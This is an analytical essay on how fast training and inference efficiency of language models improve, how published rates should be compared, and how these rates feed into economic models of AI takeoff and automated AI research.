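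The 3.2× rate includes reasoning tokens and the catch-up rates don't, which explains part of the difference. Measuring benchmark scores also seems to matter more than following record-setting models. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tracked the compute needed to match the loss of three older models. It halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher, equivalent to 1.7×, 4.1× and 3.3× per year. They didn't rely on these results because the rate depends so much on the model chosen, but all three rates are much closer to 3× than to 16×. Post-training and distillation may explain much of the difference, and so may the later dates of the catch-up data.

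The reversal also depends on the price series. Epoch AI's prices, which follow record-setting models as the catch-up calculation does, fall 13× to 27× per year after the conversions. That range overlaps with the 16× to 60× fall in training compute, but it is well above the 4× to 7.7× expected from the square-root rule, so inference is again the faster of the two with this series.

The square-root rule is especially unreliable for comparing individual models. It predicts a 3.3× fall in inference compute between the two Qwen models, close to the estimated 3.4×, but only a 1.1× fall between the two Llama models, where the actual fall per token was 8.8×.

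*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives an overall forecast of 20× for the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. Under the square-root rule, that range implies inference gains of 1.4× to 14×, which includes 3.2×. The paper also treats the slower fall in inference costs as a small reason to favour lower estimates of catch-up progress. The reversal therefore doesn't show that inference has fallen behind.

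### From training FLOP to training dollars

The comparison can also be made in dollars, by multiplying the fall in training FLOP by the gain in hardware performance per dollar. If in a year the compute needed falls by 3× and a dollar buys 1.3× as much performance, the cost falls by 3.9×. Matching a $1 million training run a year later would then cost $256,000. With Epoch AI's current hardware trend of 1.49×, the cost would fall by 4.5×, to $224,000. At the catch-up rates of 16× and 60×, a 1.3× hardware gain would cut the cost by 21× and 78×.

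The 4.6× annual fall in open-weight model prices is the closest match for this comparison because it excludes most of the markup. Dividing it by the 3.9× pretraining rate in dollars gives a ratio of 1.2. The rates in FLOP, 3.5× and 3×, give the same ratio because both dollar rates include the same hardware gain, which cancels out. Someone who gets a different ratio in dollars than in FLOP has probably used two different hardware trends or adjusted only one of the rates for hardware.

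Utilisation, the share of peak performance that a system achieves, could change the result, but it seems to have changed much less in training than it can in serving. A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists utilisation for several large training runs: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 and 55% for MegaScale in 2024. Even the rise from 30% to 55% is only 1.13× per year. The comment suggests that engineers mostly offset the growing difficulty of connecting more chips. It covers only a few runs on different hardware, so it can't rule out larger gains at particular companies.

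Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also counts only the purchase price of the hardware, excluding electricity, cooling and infrastructure. If chips make up 70% of the cost of computing and the other costs per operation stay the same, a 1.3× hardware gain lowers the total cost by only 1.19×. The cost of the training run would then fall by 3.6× instead of 3.9×, and the hardware-adjusted rate for open-weight inference would be 3.9× instead of 3.5×.

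### How much each choice matters

The table starts with the published 3.2× rate and the 3× rate for pretraining, then changes one choice at a time. The third column applies the square-root rule to the training estimate. A ratio above 1 means inference improved faster than training progress predicts.

| Choice | Measured inference rate | Rate predicted from training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: GPQA Diamond, undominated open-weight models | 3.2× | 1.7× | 1.9 |
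| Mock AIME | 3.3× | 1.7× | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, markup not removed | 3.3× | 1.7× | 1.9 |
| All open-weight models on GPQA Diamond | 0.85× | 1.7× | 0.5 |
| Hardware gain of 1.3× | 3.5× | 1.7× | 2.0 |
| Hardware gain of 1.49× | 3.1× | 1.7× | 1.8 |
| Hardware gain of 1.91× | 2.4× | 1.7× | 1.4 |
| Low end of the 90% interval for inference | 1.5× | 1.7× | 0.9 |
| High end of the 90% interval for inference | 6.8× | 1.7× | 3.9 |
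| Pretraining, slow end of the 95% interval (1.8×) | 3.2× | 1.3× | 2.4 |
| Pretraining, fast end of the 95% interval (6.3×) | 3.2× | 2.5× | 1.3 |
| Frontier progress on benchmarks (6×) | 3.2× | 2.4× | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI reviewer's guess (10×) | 3.2× | 3.2× | 1.0 |
| Catch-up progress, median (16×) | 3.2× | 4.0× | 0.8 |
| Catch-up progress, weighted mean (60×) | 3.2× | 7.7× | 0.4 |

The choice of benchmark hardly changes the ratio, but this is partly luck. After the hardware adjustment, the 90% interval is 1.4× to 7.9× for mock AIME and 0.5× to 22.5× for SWE-bench Verified. The hardware trend has a moderate effect on the ratio.

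Sampling error and the choice of training estimate matter most. If the errors in the starting case's two rates are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio is roughly 0.8 to 4. The data are therefore compatible with pretraining progress explaining the whole inference gain, even if the square-root rule holds.

A training estimate of 10× per year, which corresponds to an inference gain of 3.2×, gives the best match in the table. The match only weakly supports that estimate, because the estimate is one reviewer's guess with a wide range. In the same review, Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of training progress by almost a factor of ten. A change that large would alter the predicted inference rate by about 3×, enough to remove or reverse the gap.

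### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Both rates should hold the same kind of performance fixed, at a similar level. A rate for fixed performance also says little about the cost of the best available model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on their benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× per year.
2. Both rates should cover the same years and select models in the same way.
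3. If one rate counts the extra tokens from reasoning, the other should reflect them too.
4. A price trend needs a correction for the change in markup.
5. The hardware correction should appear only once, as a division by the gain in performance per dollar.
6. A training gain has to be converted before anyone compares it with an inference gain. Besides the square root, the result should include the cases where all the savings come from parameters or all from data.
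7. The comparison should make clear whether training compute includes post-training and the training of any teacher model.
8. The calculation should be repeated at both ends of each interval, to see whether the conclusion changes.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* opens with a comparison that fails several of these checks. It lists the pretraining estimate from Ho and colleagues (a halving time of 8 months), Dario Amodei's guess of 4× per year (6 months), and the 3× per year inference rate from Gundlach and colleagues (7½ months). These similar halving times are not three independent confirmations of one rate, as the essay also concludes. The first estimate holds loss fixed, while the third holds benchmark scores fixed. The years also differ, only the third estimate concerns inference, and Amodei's figure includes better use of hardware.

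## Putting the right rate into a model of AI takeoff

Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI could improve once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. In these models, higher training efficiency lets a developer train a better system with the same compute. Higher inference efficiency lets the developer run more copies of an existing system on the same chips, which amounts to a larger automated workforce.

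Suppose a company can run 1,000 copies of a system that does research as well as a person, and it never buys another chip. At 3.2× per year, the hardware-adjusted rate for open-weight models, it could run about 10,000 copies after two years. At 40× per year, the rate at which the token price of matching GPT-4 fell, it could run 1.6 million. The 40× rate is wrong here because part of the price fall came from cheaper chips and lower markups, which don't help a fixed set of chips run more copies. But removing those effects from the same price series still leaves 13× to 27× per year, or 170 to 730 times as many copies after two years, so the choice of price data matters as much as the adjustment for chip prices and markups.

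Gundlach and colleagues describe inference progress as a crucial parameter in models of self-improving AI, and cite *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, as an example. In a 2025 post, they estimated that inference efficiency improves by 3× to 10× per year. They concluded that at that pace, with limited investment and hardware, an AI workforce could not expand overwhelmingly fast unless algorithmic progress sped up.

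### One rate for both kinds of efficiency

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimated a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's model multiplies physical compute by a measure of software quality to get "effective compute". Doubling software quality has the same effect as doubling the number of FLOP, both for training systems and for running them.

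Davidson assumed that software quality doubles every 2.5 years, or grows 1.3× per year. Most measurements in specific fields suggested a doubling every one to two years, but he conservatively assumed slower progress for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years earlier.

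Using one rate for both training and inference efficiency is right only if better methods reduce the number of parameters (the factor *a*) and not the amount of training data (the factor *b*). If the gains were split evenly between the two, Davidson's 1.3× for training would mean only 1.15× for inference.

This simplification probably does little harm to his conclusions. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP and running one copy would take 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, both with 2020 methods. If the training run lasted 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, the same chips could afterwards run 10¹³ copies, which matches his figure of roughly 10 trillion. Software progress cancels out of this calculation because he assumes it helps training and inference equally. If software had instead improved training 1,000-fold and inference by only the square root of that, the chips could run about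 300 billion copies. That is still far more than the tens of thousands of people who were working on the software of leading AI systems.

### Models built on training efficiency

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress could keep accelerating even on fixed hardware. One objection is that training runs and experiments take too long. Forethought replies that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, so they could keep getting faster.

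The argument depends on the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple in a year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If research effort has to grow ninefold to triple efficiency, the return is ln 3 / ln 9 = 0.5. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, notes that both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024.

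Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. They take their 3× annual rate from Ho and colleagues. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from many benchmarks. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing hardware if:

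- return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They assume that research effort also triples each year, which makes the first term 1. For the last term, they estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of training compute, and that better efficiency has the same effect as more compute. The condition then holds if each extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

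As a rough check, the researchers used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or a 9% gain per point. This is below the 15% threshold, even though they think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

The table shows how the threshold changes if only the efficiency rate changes.

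| Efficiency rate used | Index points gained per year at fixed compute | Required gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (pretraining) | 7.1 | 15% |
| 10× (Epoch AI reviewer's guess) | 15.0 | 7% |
| 40× (token price of matching GPT-4) | 24.0 | 5% |

Any rate above about 7× per year would lower the threshold below 9% and reverse the conclusion. The 40× rate doesn't belong in this formula, because it measures prices instead of training compute. The 10× guess is a more serious alternative, since it includes post-training, which also affects the index. But it doesn't fit the other numbers. Training compute has grown by 4× to 5× per year, which would add another 9 to 10 points, for a total of about 25 points per year. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 is only 16 points ahead of a model released more than a year earlier.

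Anyone who changes the efficiency rate should also change the estimated effect of compute on capability. If both numbers come from the same fit, much of the change cancels out, because a smaller effect of compute implies faster efficiency progress.

Another weakness is that the 3× rate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, while the figures for growth in research staff and computing come from more recent years. In a note published by the research organisation METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

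A rate measured while training runs were growing may also be too high for a takeoff model that assumes fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms don't help until the developer gets more compute. But developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs.

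The paper covers inference efficiency only in an appendix, which defines effective inference compute as inference efficiency times the compute available for inference. This adds another feedback loop. Better systems find ways to run AI with less compute, so more AI researchers can work at once and find better training methods. The paper doesn't assign a rate to inference efficiency. The hardware-adjusted 3.2× could serve as that rate, but only after a correction for its overlap with the training rate.

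### Counting a smaller model twice

Multiplying 3× for training by 3.2× for inference gives 9.6× per year, but this counts some of the same progress twice. A smaller model that performs as well as an older one takes less compute to train and less to run, so it contributes to both rates.

The invented model has 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. If a year of progress reduces both requirements by 1.7×, training efficiency triples. The developer could then train a model with 5.8 billion parameters on 115 billion tokens, get the same performance as before, and run 1.7× as many copies. Or it could keep the original size and amount of data and get a better model, equivalent to one with 17 billion parameters under the old methods. The better model uses as much compute per token as the original, so the developer couldn't run more copies than before.

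If a takeoff model uses the whole training gain to make better systems, it has already used the reduction in parameters. The number of copies should then grow by the inference gain divided by *a*.

| Source of the 3× training gain | *a* | Growth in copies per year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less data only | 1.0 | 3.2× | 10× |
| Equal reductions in data and parameters | 1.7 | 1.85× | 3.4× |
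| Fewer parameters only | 3.0 | 1.07× | 1.1× |

Even the corrected rates may be too high for the newest systems, because some of the remaining gain comes from overtraining and distillation.

Combining better systems with more copies requires an exchange rate between the two. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring effective AI labour as the number of copies multiplied by a measure of their quality. Using the trade-offs that Villalobos and Atkinson found between training and inference compute, they estimate that each index point is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Tripling training efficiency adds 7.1 points, which is equivalent to having 2.9 to 8.5 times as many copies. With an even split, the two kinds of progress would together increase effective labour by 5× to 16× per year. Without the correction for double counting, the increase would be 9× to 27×.

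### The rising cost of the newest systems

A company that wanted to automate research would probably use its best system, so the price of matching an older one is a poor guide to the company's costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on each benchmark rose by 3× to 18× per year, even as inference prices fell. They explain that if the price of inference drops 10× but a small improvement in performance takes 100× as much inference, running the best system costs 10× more. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

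The exact range is uncertain because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and only five on each of the other two benchmarks. Spending also matters more on some benchmarks than on others. On GPQA Diamond, record scores rose 48% faster than scores at a fixed price, but on SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME they rose only 12% to 14% faster.

Higher inference costs can also slow research directly, by making reinforcement learning and testing more expensive. A takeoff model should therefore start with the cost of each new system when it first appears, and apply the fixed-performance trend only after that.

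Toby Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain disagree about how long these high costs will last. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly through longer outputs. If so, its benefits require more spending on inference, which, unlike training costs, recurs with every use. Ord therefore expects the growth in compute that has driven recent progress to weaken, with lasting costs for users.

In his reply for Epoch AI, Denain agrees that costs can be high at first but doubts that they stay high. One of Ord's analyses compared the cost of running models with the length of the tasks they could complete, but it included only models that were among the best when released, so it couldn't show how much cheaper the same tasks became later. Denain imagines an AI system that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fell by 10× per year, the upper end of his estimate,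 the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

Denain's argument is stronger for tasks that remain useful for years, and Ord's is stronger for research at the frontier, where each new system soon replaces the last. The speed of takeoff matters too. If costs fell 10× per year, the $50,000 job would still cost about $16,000 after six months. If they fell 66% per quarter, the rate Emberson and Roodman found for newly reached levels of performance, it would cost about $5,800. A very fast takeoff might leave little time for costs to fall at past rates, although AI systems that sped up research might also make costs fall faster.

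### Comparing AI with human researchers

Denain also credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that high initial costs should be compared with what people would charge for the same work. A task that costs $50,000 to run is cheap if a human team would charge $200,000 for it.

METR made this comparison for research on training efficiency, using a contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, interviews with two of the most active contributors suggested that each 1% improvement in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already heavily optimised.

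Cunningham and colleagues report that the AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers kept making progress as spending rose. The comparison is uncertain because the human cost is a rough estimate and the agents' curve comes from a single run. It also covers only one task, and contributors had already found many of the easier improvements.

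If this pattern holds more widely, running more copies of current systems would do little to speed up AI research once they had found the easy improvements. Faster gains in inference efficiency would make those improvements cheaper to find, but further progress would depend on people or on better AI systems.
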